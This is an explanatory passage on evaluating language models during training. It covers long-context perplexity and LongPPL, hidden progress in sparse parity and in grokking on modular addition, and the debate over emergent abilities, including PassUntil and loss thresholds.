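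The depth-grown model gained more from the examples than the standard model did, as its larger token-loss difference would suggest. The looped model also had a larger token-loss difference, but the standard model nearly caught up with it when given eight examples. Two models and one set of problems are too few to estimate how often the measure is misleading, but they show that it can be wrong about which model gains more from examples.

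### Averages over long documents

The token-loss difference stops at about 500 tokens, and many models now accept contexts of 100,000 or more. Developers often evaluate these models by averaging the loss over all the tokens of long documents, such as whole books. They usually report the result as perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

With a loss of 2 nats, the perplexity is about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens each time.

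This measure subtracts nothing, so it registers an improvement that is equal at every position. Like any average loss, though, it dilutes a change that affects only a few tokens. Most words in a book can be predicted from the last few pages about as well as from the whole book. If 1% of the tokens depend on something further back, and a model lowers its loss on those by 1 nat, the average falls by only 0.01 nats. The model would give the correct token almost three times the probability in those places, but its perplexity would fall only from 7.39 to 7.32.

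*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared four models on 50 books. Three were built for contexts of at least 100,000 tokens. The fourth, Llama 2 7B, has a window of 4,096 tokens and predicted each token from the previous 4,000 or so. The paper also tested the long-context models on retrieval by asking them to recall one cat's name from a list of 3,200 people and the names of their cats.

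| Model | Context available | Average loss (nats) | Perplexity | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN 7B | Up to 76,000 tokens | 1.878 | 6.5 | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | About 4,000 tokens | 1.935 | 6.9 | Not tested |
| LongLoRA 7B | Up to 76,000 tokens | 2.002 | 7.4 | 48.5% |
| Yi 6B | Up to 76,000 tokens | 2.069 | 7.9 | 38% |

Llama 2 beat two of the three long-context models while seeing only a small part of the book at a time. YaRN had the lowest loss but was by far the worst at retrieval. LongLoRA did best at retrieval and at the study's two other tasks, summarising meetings and answering questions about stories.

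The scoring method somewhat favoured Llama 2. Its window slid along the text, so nearly every token had 4,000 tokens before it, while the other models started afresh with each 76,000-token chunk. This probably made little difference, because only about one token in twenty falls within the first 4,000 of a chunk. A more serious limitation is that three separately developed models differ in many ways besides their use of distant text, and three points can't establish whether perplexity and skill are related in general.

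Another experiment by the same group suggests why a short window raises the loss so little. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used six books to measure how the loss of the same three long-context models changed with the amount of context. Extending the context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the average loss by only 0.06 to 0.08 nats, whereas the best and worst long-context models in the table above differ by 0.19 nats. A model with no access to distant text can therefore make up for it by being slightly better at local prediction.

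The same measurements complicate the dilution account, which assumes that a few tokens gain a lot and the rest don't change. When the context doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, 40 to 45% of tokens became more probable and 35 to 42% became less probable. Much of these changes cancelled out, so the average loss fell by less than 0.01 nats. Gains were largest for nouns, adjectives, the first tokens of words, and phrases that recurred in the added text.

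Not all of the gain came from useful information, either. With more context, the models became more confident in their top guess whether or not it was right, and Hu and colleagues think this overconfidence may be one reason perplexity keeps falling as the context grows.

### When perplexity does track long-context skill

*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) found a clearer relationship. It compared different ways of extending the context window of the same base model. Among methods that compute attention exactly rather than approximately, those with lower perplexity generally did better on long-context tasks. The study attributes the earlier negative results to noisy data and a lack of controlled comparisons.

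That explanation is plausible because variants of one base model share almost all of their general knowledge, so a difference in loss between them is more likely to come from how they handle long contexts. Between unrelated models, the same difference could have many other causes.

Even models trained on the same data can score very differently on long-context tasks. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, with the same tokenizer, and varied only details of the architecture. They then trained each model on a further 10 billion tokens with 64,000-token contexts to extend its context window. Scores on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks that includes question answering and retrieval, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

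Training loss was a poor predictor of these differences. Bertsch and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in HELMET scores that a straight-line fit accounts for. It was 0.29 for the loss at the end of initial training and only 0.06 for the loss at the end of the long-context stage. For perplexity on held-out text, the highest R² was 0.39, on Wikipedia articles, and it was 0.20 or less on academic texts and code. The best predictor, with an R² of 0.67, was a count of how many of four design choices a model used, one of which was to let most layers attend to only the nearest 4,096 tokens.

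One study applied different extension methods to a fixed model, and the other applied a fixed extension method to different architectures. Average loss may be a fair guide when only the extension method varies, but a poor one when the architecture varies. Successive checkpoints of one run are more like the first case because they share an architecture and much of their knowledge. But their general ability also changes, and in comparisons between unrelated models, differences in general ability outweigh the effect of distant text on the average loss.

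### Scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text

The remedy for dilution is again to measure the affected tokens separately. Fang and colleagues proposed LongPPL, a metric that does this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that it correlates robustly with performance on long-context tasks, while ordinary perplexity often does not.

LongPPL uses a second, reference model to choose the tokens. In the version described by Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, the reference is Llama 3.1 8B. It reads each document twice, once with the full context and once with only a local chunk of up to 4,000 tokens. A token qualifies if it passes two tests:

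loss with full context < 2

loss with local chunk − loss with full context > 2

The first test requires the reference model to give the token a probability of at least 13.5% given the full context, which removes tokens that are hard to predict even then. The second requires that probability to be at least 7.4 times what the model gives the token with only the local chunk. The name of a minor character who returns after fifty pages could pass both tests, but the word "the" rarely would.

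LongPPL is e raised to the evaluated model's average loss on the chosen tokens when it reads the documents with full context. The choice of tokens does not depend on the evaluated model's failures, and every checkpoint is scored on the same tokens.

The metric can only include tokens that the reference model could predict from distant text, so it will hardly register a skill that the reference lacks. It also measures the evaluated model's loss only with full context, without comparing it to the loss with less context, so a model that has learned more about the world may predict the chosen tokens better without using text from any further back.

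Qiao and colleagues therefore report a companion figure, ShortPPL, on tokens that the reference model predicts better from the local chunk than from the full context. An improvement in ShortPPL mainly reflects general skill. A document can also have too few qualifying tokens to average. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), documents with fewer than ten gave unstable and occasionally enormous values, so that study left them out.

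Among the 26 models of Bertsch and colleagues, LongPPL agreed closely with HELMET and with RULER, a set of artificial tasks that mostly involve finding information planted in a long text. Ordinary loss was a poor predictor of the same models' long-context scores. This contrast is the strongest evidence that the choice of tokens matters, because the models share data and an extension procedure, which rules out many other explanations.

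### LongPPL and task scores across checkpoints

Qiao and colleagues used LongPPL to follow a training run. Their largest model, with 1.22 billion parameters, was first trained on short contexts and then on about 100 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000. Individual checkpoints fluctuated, so about every 4 billion tokens they averaged the parameters of the four most recent ones and evaluated the averaged model.

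LongPPL fell throughout the run, and its logarithm closely followed a power law in D, the number of long-context training tokens so far:

log(LongPPL) = B / D^β + C

Here B, β and C are constants fitted to the run. A fit to the first sixth of the run gave a reasonable forecast of the rest. The formula is less useful for predicting where improvement will end. In the more general version, which also covers model size and earlier training, the fitted constant is negative, so the predicted loss would eventually fall below zero. Since that is impossible, Qiao and colleagues treat the law as valid only over the range they tested.

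RULER scores also rose over the run, with no clear sign of levelling off. Most of the gain came from retrieval tasks of intermediate difficulty, as expected if scores were near their ceiling on the easy tasks and near their floor on the hardest. Longer training still helped after Qiao and colleagues extended the context to 128,000 tokens and after they fine-tuned the model on practical tasks, although scores fluctuated between checkpoints.

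This agreement over time is weaker evidence for LongPPL than it may appear. Any two quantities that improve steadily during training will be correlated, even if they are barely related, so an ordinary loss might have tracked RULER scores just as well. A harder test is whether the metric stays informative when the task score stops changing.

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports such a case in a much larger model, Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion parameters in total. During 200 billion tokens of long-context training, the model's scores levelled off early on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which it has to find a single planted fact in a long text. The paper calls this "fake saturation". An analysis based on perplexity showed the model still improving, and agreed better than the test scores with its performance on downstream tasks. According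 to the paper, the model did not saturate until it had trained on more than 150 billion tokens.

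## Learning while the score stays at chance: parity and modular addition

Perplexity still tracked Hunyuan's progress, but on some artificial tasks even the loss on new examples stays flat for most of the run, so neither finer scoring nor repeated sampling would reveal much. These tasks are simple enough that researchers could work out exactly what a network has to learn, and they found progress inside the networks that the loss didn't show.

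### Sparse parity

Take strings of 50 random bits, and label each string 1 if bits 7, 19 and 42 contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees the strings and labels but doesn't know which positions matter. This is a sparse parity problem with n = 50 bits, of which k = 3 are relevant.

Suppose the learner has worked out that bits 7 and 19 matter. Whatever their values, the label still depends on bit 42, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing two of the three positions therefore gives an accuracy of exactly 50%. Guessing all three positions and getting one wrong also gives 50%. Of the 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50, only one does better than chance.

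The hard part is the computation, not getting enough data. Each example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 20 examples would usually single out the right one. But gradient descent learns from noisy averages over examples, and methods that learn this way need a number of steps that grows roughly as n^k.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained about 100 million models on such problems, most of them tiny. Each step used fresh random strings, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. The main experiments covered 15 network designs, including two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units and single neurons with a wave-shaped response. They tested each design on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with two to four relevant bits and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples per step. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate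 at which a fifth or more of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Small transformers also learned the task, though less reliably.

With almost every design, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. The exceptions were wide networks whose hidden units raise their input to the power k. Their error fell steadily from the start, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

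### How the relevant weights grow

Barak and colleagues show that even when a partly correct guess scores no better than chance, a neuron reading all the bits at once can pick up a signal for gradient descent to follow. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the label is the product of the relevant bits. One such neuron has equal weights on every bit and switches on when most of the bits are +1.

The gradient on a bit's weight depends on the average of the label times that bit, over the strings that switch the neuron on. This product has k − 1 bits if the bit is relevant, because multiplying by it cancels it out of the label, and k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. A majority vote among all the bits correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the weights on relevant bits get larger gradients.

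With five bits, two of them relevant, and a loss that simply rewards agreement with the label, the first step on average raises each relevant weight by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers each irrelevant one by 1/16. The gap between them narrows as the problem grows. For 50 bits and k = 3, detecting it takes roughly 2,500 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A network designed to be easy to analyse shows why accuracy lags so far behind the weights. It splits the bits into k groups with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums. If all weights start at 1, the irrelevant ones stay there on average, while each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. For k = 3 this gives

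w(t) = 1 / (1 − t)

where t is time, in units that make the weight infinite at t = 1. The table applies this formula to three groups of 101 bits.

| Time t | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 51.5% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 99.9% |

The 100 irrelevant bits in each group typically add up to about +10 or −10, so the relevant bit has little influence on the sign of the sum until its weight approaches 10. At t = 0.75 the weight has quadrupled, but the rise in accuracy is too small to detect with a test of 1,000 strings, which has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Barak and colleagues prove that, with three or more relevant bits, such a network has an error of at least 49% for a share of the time before success that approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

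Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks is less complete because it requires batches so large that the relevant bits stand out after a single step. In the experiments, networks learned with batches as small as one example, and the evidence for gradual growth in those runs comes from measurements.

### Evidence against random search

Training would also show a plateau followed by a sudden drop if it searched at random until it found the answer. Every attempt would then have the same small chance of success, so a run would be more likely to finish on its first attempt than on any later one. About 7% of runs, or 67,000 in a million, would finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues plotted the convergence times of a million runs and found no such early successes.

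The starting weights also affected convergence time more than the random choice of training examples did. Runs that began from the same random weights but saw different examples converged at similar times. If training were a random search, widening the network would amount to running more searches in parallel, but wider networks did not converge proportionally faster. In experiments with widths of up to 3 million neurons, convergence time stopped falling beyond a certain width.

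So the state of a network during the plateau contains information about when it will succeed. Barak and colleagues call any quantity that contains such information a progress measure. They point out that this definition is loose. For a program that works through a fixed list of guesses, the number of guesses made so far would qualify.

The most direct measure is the size of the weights on the relevant bits, which grew during the plateau. The loss began to fall only once those weights had grown larger than all the weights on irrelevant bits. This measure requires knowing which bits are relevant, but another measure, the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value, does not. Over 100 times as many steps, a weight pushed steadily in one direction moves 100 times as far, while one that wanders at random typically moves only 10 times as far. In the plotted runs, the largest distance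 clearly grew faster than random wandering would explain while loss and accuracy were flat.

Barak and colleagues also trained networks repeatedly on a small, fixed set of strings. With the right settings, those networks first fitted the training strings but did badly on new ones, and learned the general rule only much later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on arithmetic.

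### How a transformer learns to add on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such transformer had learned. The task was to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

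Training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low, so both curves were flat for thousands of epochs (passes through the training set, each a single training step here). Test accuracy then rose to nearly 100% around epoch 10,000.

The network's solution treats addition as rotation. On a clock face with 113 hours, adding b to a means turning the hand by a and then by b. Full turns make no difference, which is the same as taking the remainder. The network uses several such clocks, each running at a different speed. On a clock with frequency k, each unit turns the hand by k/113 of a circle. The calculation has four steps:

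1. Turn each input into a hand position on each clock, stored as a cosine and a sine. For the number a, the angle is 2πka/113.
2. Combine the two positions into the position for a + b, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, calculate cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. Add up these values over all the clocks and choose the answer with the highest total.

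This network used five clocks, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs more than one because on any single clock some wrong answer scores 0.998, just below the correct answer's 1. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer one higher scores about −2.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's output. The loss rose substantially when they removed any one of the five, and fell by 70% when they kept only those five, so the rest of the output was slightly hurting performance.

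### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Applying the same operation to earlier checkpoints gives two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It shows how well the network would do if it relied entirely on the rotation method. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those five frequencies are removed. Removing them makes little difference if the network has memorised its answers, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, but a network that gets its answers by rotation fails without them.

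Together the two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network moved from memorised answers to the rotation method without any visible change in training or test loss. The falling restricted loss showed that the rotation method was forming, but the memorised solution still spoiled the answers to unseen sums. Test loss dropped only after training had removed the memorised solution.

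Nanda and colleagues attribute this removal to weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. The rotation method solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it.

In a typical run without weight decay, the network memorised the training pairs and never generalised. Its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no rotation method was forming. During the first several thousand epochs, the training and test curves look much alike with and without weight decay, but excluded loss distinguishes the run that is progressing toward a solution from the one that is not.

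Grokking also depends on reusing a small training set. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on an endless supply of new five-digit additions, training and test loss fell together. The same kind of model grokked when it had only 700 additions to train on. Even with endless new data, individual digits of the answer improved in sudden steps, one of which was not visible in the average loss because it overlapped with another.

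### Were the measures built with hindsight?

Computing restricted loss at epoch 5,000 requires knowing which frequencies the network will use at epoch 14,000, and these differ from run to run. A network trained on 40% of the pairs instead of 30% ended up with 17, 43, 49 and 55, none of which the first network used. Other networks used as few as two frequencies or as many as nine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes how researchers usually derive a measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

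This is a serious objection to using such measures for monitoring. Developers need them most when the score is flat and nobody knows whether the model will ever learn the task, but at that point there is no finished mechanism to derive them from. Selection is also a risk, because a network contains so many quantities that some will happen to rise during any plateau.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that do not require the list of key frequencies. The concentration of the network's weights on a few frequencies rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was also falling. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly throughout circuit formation. This gives a much earlier sign that something is changing, but it doesn't show what the network is learning, or whether it is learning anything useful.

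How much the objection matters depends on what the measures are for. Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain a sudden change, and a retrospective measure is enough for that. Selection is also less of a worry here, because removing the key frequencies from the finished network destroys its performance, which shows that the network relies on them. Nanda and colleagues accept that their measures apply to one small task, took a great deal of manual work and can't predict when a network will generalise.

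They also suggest that researchers could work out a mechanism in a small model and then use it to follow larger ones. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tested this idea on induction heads, which depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. The earlier head appears first, and researchers can measure it before the model shows any sign of induction. Dong used five Pythia models to fit a formula for the delay between the two heads, then applied it with the same constants to six other models. Its predictions of the step at which induction heads would appear had a median error of 5%, or 4 to 13% depending on how one defines appearance. Predictions based on randomly chosen heads were off by 42.5%, no better than guessing.

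This is a real forecast, although it comes from a single-author preprint and covers models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It was possible because researchers already knew the mechanism of induction. If they didn't know a skill's mechanism, they would have no earlier head to watch.

Dong also disagrees with Barak and colleagues about how plateaus end. Dong argues that the last missing parts of a mechanism form together in a single chance event, and that getting all but one of them right brings no benefit. In the parity experiments, however, the relevant weights grew steadily and no run succeeded early by chance. The two accounts may apply to different networks and tasks. If Dong is right about language models, even a good progress measure could only give the probability that a skill will appear soon, because the final step would depend partly on chance.

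### Measures that don't need the solution

Researchers have since looked for measures that don't require a known mechanism. Kangaslahti and colleagues sort training examples by how their losses change, which doesn't require a list of skills either. Their method first finds the directions in parameter space with the highest loss curvature. For each token, it then estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along each direction, and groups tokens whose loss curves along these directions change at the same time.

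A 9-million-parameter model learned to add three-digit numbers, and its average loss flattened after about 1,000 steps. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but did not isolate carrying a 1. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the tokens were carries. Splitting the loss by direction before grouping raised this to 97%. More than a third of the groups from the directional split improved suddenly after the average loss had flattened, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

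In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, many of the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Here people had to decide what each group meant, partly by reading examples. The method doesn't need the solution in advance, but it does need checkpoints from the whole run, so only after the run ends can it show which improvements a flat curve concealed. The calculations also require a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have only applied them to small models.

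In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them. After the training loss had levelled off, the routes that training examples took through the experts kept changing. The routes were close to random and specific to each example at first, but later became more regular, and different examples shared more of them. Li and colleagues propose measuring this change during a run, and report that the measures track performance on practical tasks with very little extra computation and without a test set.

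That comes closer to what a developer needs, but two quantities tracking each other is weak evidence when both drift in one direction over a run, as LongPPL and RULER do. More convincing evidence would come from runs in which the routes became more regular without performance improving, or performance improved without the routes becoming more regular. A measure of how regular the routes are also can't show which skill the model is about to learn.

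Another approach predicts particular skills from related ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters acquired skills in much the same order, even across model families and different training data. Tasks with similar function vectors, the compact task representations described earlier, also had similar learning curves. The study could use this similarity to predict the learning curve of a task that combines simpler skills, without testing the model on that task. This method doesn't require knowing how the model performs the task, but it needs learning curves for other tasks, so it is less useful for a skill unlike any already measured.

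Even a reliable internal measure does not show what a model can currently do. According to *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), transformers can represent important intermediate results of a calculation well before their predictions improve much. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) finds a similar delay in language models. Early in training, the last layer, which turns internal representations into next-token probabilities, lags behind the others, so the model's answers reflect less than its internal state contains. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from that state, would overestimate what the model can express. The lag can also distort comparisons between two training recipes partway through a run, because the recipe with better scores may only have a last layer that develops faster.

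## Scores stuck at zero and finer ways of scoring

Reading progress from a model's internal state is hard, but developers can often learn enough by scoring its answers more finely. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, earns credit with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match rate | Chance of scoring zero on 100 items |
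|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | Almost none |

Suppose an answer is scored correct only if all ten of its steps are correct, and errors are independent. A checkpoint whose accuracy per step rises from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a fifth fewer errors, but there is about an even chance that it scores zero on a 100-item test both before and after. The same gain from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 24 points to the expected score. Steady progress therefore looks like a flat line followed by a jump. Real errors aren't independent, so the exact numbers will differ, but scores on long answers will still follow this kind of curve.

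Jumps like this became famous in comparisons between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models wouldn't predict it. The same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints of one model.

### Jumps that disappear under another metric

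Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. On this measure the models improved smoothly with size.

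They also generated more test questions. On the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts. Four models are too few to establish the shape of a curve, but the result shows that the earlier zeros came partly from small tests.

For models they couldn't query, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92% of the cases in a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The 92% share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use these two metrics. Results from LaMDA, a family of Google models, are more direct evidence. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, its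 Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities, improved without a jump.

A stricter score can also make smooth improvement look sudden. Small image classifiers improved smoothly with size at recognising single handwritten digits, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several digits correctly at once. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some of the published examples of emergent abilities in language models appear to be artefacts of the analysis, but not that language models can't have such abilities.

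### Sampling until an answer passes

A developer who needs working code may not care that a broken program is only a few tokens away from a correct one. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore kept the all-or-nothing score and measured it more precisely. (This is a different team from the Hu and colleagues who studied perplexity.) Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to an item until r of them pass, records the total number of samples K, and estimates the probability of passing as

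P ≈ r / K

They set r to 1 or 2.

If a model solves an item once in 10,000 tries, 100 samples will contain no success 99% of the time, so the item's pass@100 (the probability that at least one of 100 sampled answers is correct) is 1%. The first success takes 10,000 samples on average. If a later checkpoint solves the item once in 1,000 tries, 100 samples will still contain no success 90% of the time, but the drop in the number of samples PassUntil needs, to about a tenth as many, reveals the improvement.

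The estimate for a single item is rough. With r = 1, the first success arrives within about 1,050 samples in a tenth of runs and takes more than 23,000 in another tenth. Lucky early successes also inflate the average of r/K, which in this example is about nine times the true probability. Waiting for a second success reduces that to about twice the true value, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead of r/K removes the bias.

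Sampling takes the most compute when the model is weakest. Hu and colleagues stopped after 10,000 samples per item on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and after 100,000 on their other tasks. One model could need up to 1.6 million answers for HumanEval alone. They report that sampling stopped well before the limit for many items, but they don't give the total compute used. The limit also means the method can miss rare successes, since an item with a pass probability of 1 in 10,000 would have a 37% chance of reaching the HumanEval limit without one.

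### How well PassUntil predicted a larger model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and text. They used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. As in the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues, they assumed that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. The pass probability is then

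P(N) = e^(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are constants fitted to the smaller models. They fitted this curve once to the average for each test, and then separately to each item.

| Test | Actual pass rate | Error when fitting the average | Error when fitting each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code models | 5.99% | 9% too high | 0.05% too low |
| HumanEval, code and text models | 4.28% | 21% too high | 3% too high |
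| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 9% too high | 2% too high |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 9% too low | 19% too high |

The errors are percentages of the actual rate. The 0.05% in the paper's abstract is the best of the eight predictions and must be partly luck, because the estimates for single items are so rough. Fitting each item separately usually helped because easy items approach 100% while hard ones are still near zero. For hard items with too few successes to fit, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the reference answer.

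These are good results for pass rates that an ordinary test would record as zero or close to it. However, the extrapolation was short, since the 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.5 times as much computation to train as the largest model used for the fit.

Finer measurement didn't make every task predictable either. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, such as rewriting dates in an odd format. On five of them, the pass rate grew faster than the formula predicts, so an extrapolation from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes even in 100,000 samples.

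Hu and colleagues prove that if every step of a multi-step task follows the formula, the hardest step eventually holds back the combined pass rate, which then grows more slowly than the formula predicts. Because combining such steps doesn't explain this acceleration, they suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models get larger. A curve based on two mechanisms fits better, but it has more adjustable constants, and they describe their test of the idea as superficial.

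### Why guessing breaks the method

PassUntil needs tasks that a model can't pass by guessing. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing passes after four samples on average. If training raises its pass rate from 25% to 25.1%, telling the two rates apart would take about 1.4 million samples from each checkpoint. On an open-ended question, a rise from zero to 0.1% usually shows up within a few thousand samples.

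Guessing can also affect open-ended questions. Emoji Movie asks for the title of a film described in emojis, and some titles, such as *It*, are common words that any model will eventually produce. Small and large models had similar pass rates on these items. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 items for reasons like this.

### A threshold that remains with finer metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored multiple-choice tests using the probabilities of the options instead of sampled answers and still found a plateau.

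Researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 datasets. They plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. Checkpoints from models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer scored about the same as a large one with the same loss.

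On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose gradually. These four were GSM8K, its Chinese translation, and two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all remained near chance on these four datasets.

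The answer to an MMLU question is a single letter, so exact-match scoring of long answers can't explain the plateau. On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the average probability of the right option, which has no cut-off between right and wrong. This probability began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did.

### How a Brier score can improve without better answers

The Brier score turned at the threshold as well, but it had already been improving before then. For one question it is

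Brier score = Σ (y_j − p_j)²

where p_j is the probability the model gives to option j, and y_j is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The table shows three models that ignore the question and always give the same probabilities, on a test where each letter is right a quarter of the time.

| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Average Brier score | Average probability of the right option |
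|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.50 | 25% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.02 | 25% |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.75 | 25% |

The Brier score halves from the first model to the last because the preference for A changes, although none of the models has learned anything about the questions. The average probability of the right option stays the same, so it better indicates whether learning has begun.

Du and colleagues conclude that improvements in Brier score don't count as progress on the task while the score is above 0.75. This holds on MMLU and C-Eval, because neither accuracy nor the probability of the right option had improved, but not in general. A model that is always completely certain and gets half of the questions right has a Brier score of 1.0, which is worse than uniform guessing, even though it gets more questions right than guessing would.

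They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. The published values suggest that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks they plotted. The smaller models' smooth improvement may then reflect only a weakening preference for certain options.

The loss on the right answer can mislead in a similar way. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the perplexity of right and wrong options fell together and separated only at the end of training. Bits per byte, which divides the loss on a reference answer by the answer's length, can improve simply because a model has learned what answers usually look like.

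### Where the two sides disagree

The two accounts are compatible for long answers. Exact match hides steady gains on these, and Du and colleagues' results don't contradict that. They tried continuous metrics only on MMLU and C-Eval, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain part of the plateau on GSM8K. Sampling thousands of answers from the checkpoints above the threshold would help settle this.

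A threshold is also compatible with the narrower claim that some reported jumps are artefacts, since Schaeffer and colleagues allow that others may be genuine. The curves of Du and colleagues stay flat and then begin to climb, rather than jumping instantly.

On multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues take the smooth Brier scores as evidence that a continuous metric removes the jump, but Du and colleagues disagree. Du and colleagues have the better evidence, because the probability of the right option also stayed flat, and that measure isn't affected by a fixed preference for one letter.

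Schaeffer and colleagues expect a suitable metric to make improvement predictable, whereas Du and colleagues think you can't predict what will happen below the threshold from models above it. The PassUntil results support each view on some tasks. A simple formula worked reasonably well on three tests, but performance on five others improved faster than the formula allowed.

The threshold of 2.2 is specific to one training corpus and tokenizer, so other developers can't use it as a target. Its cause is also uncertain. Du and colleagues suggest that the four datasets are harder than the rest. Alternatively, the models may first have to learn to answer with a letter, though that can't be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

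### Runs that differ only in their random seed

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is still contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that others remain, for example as differences between training runs. These differences can come from random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

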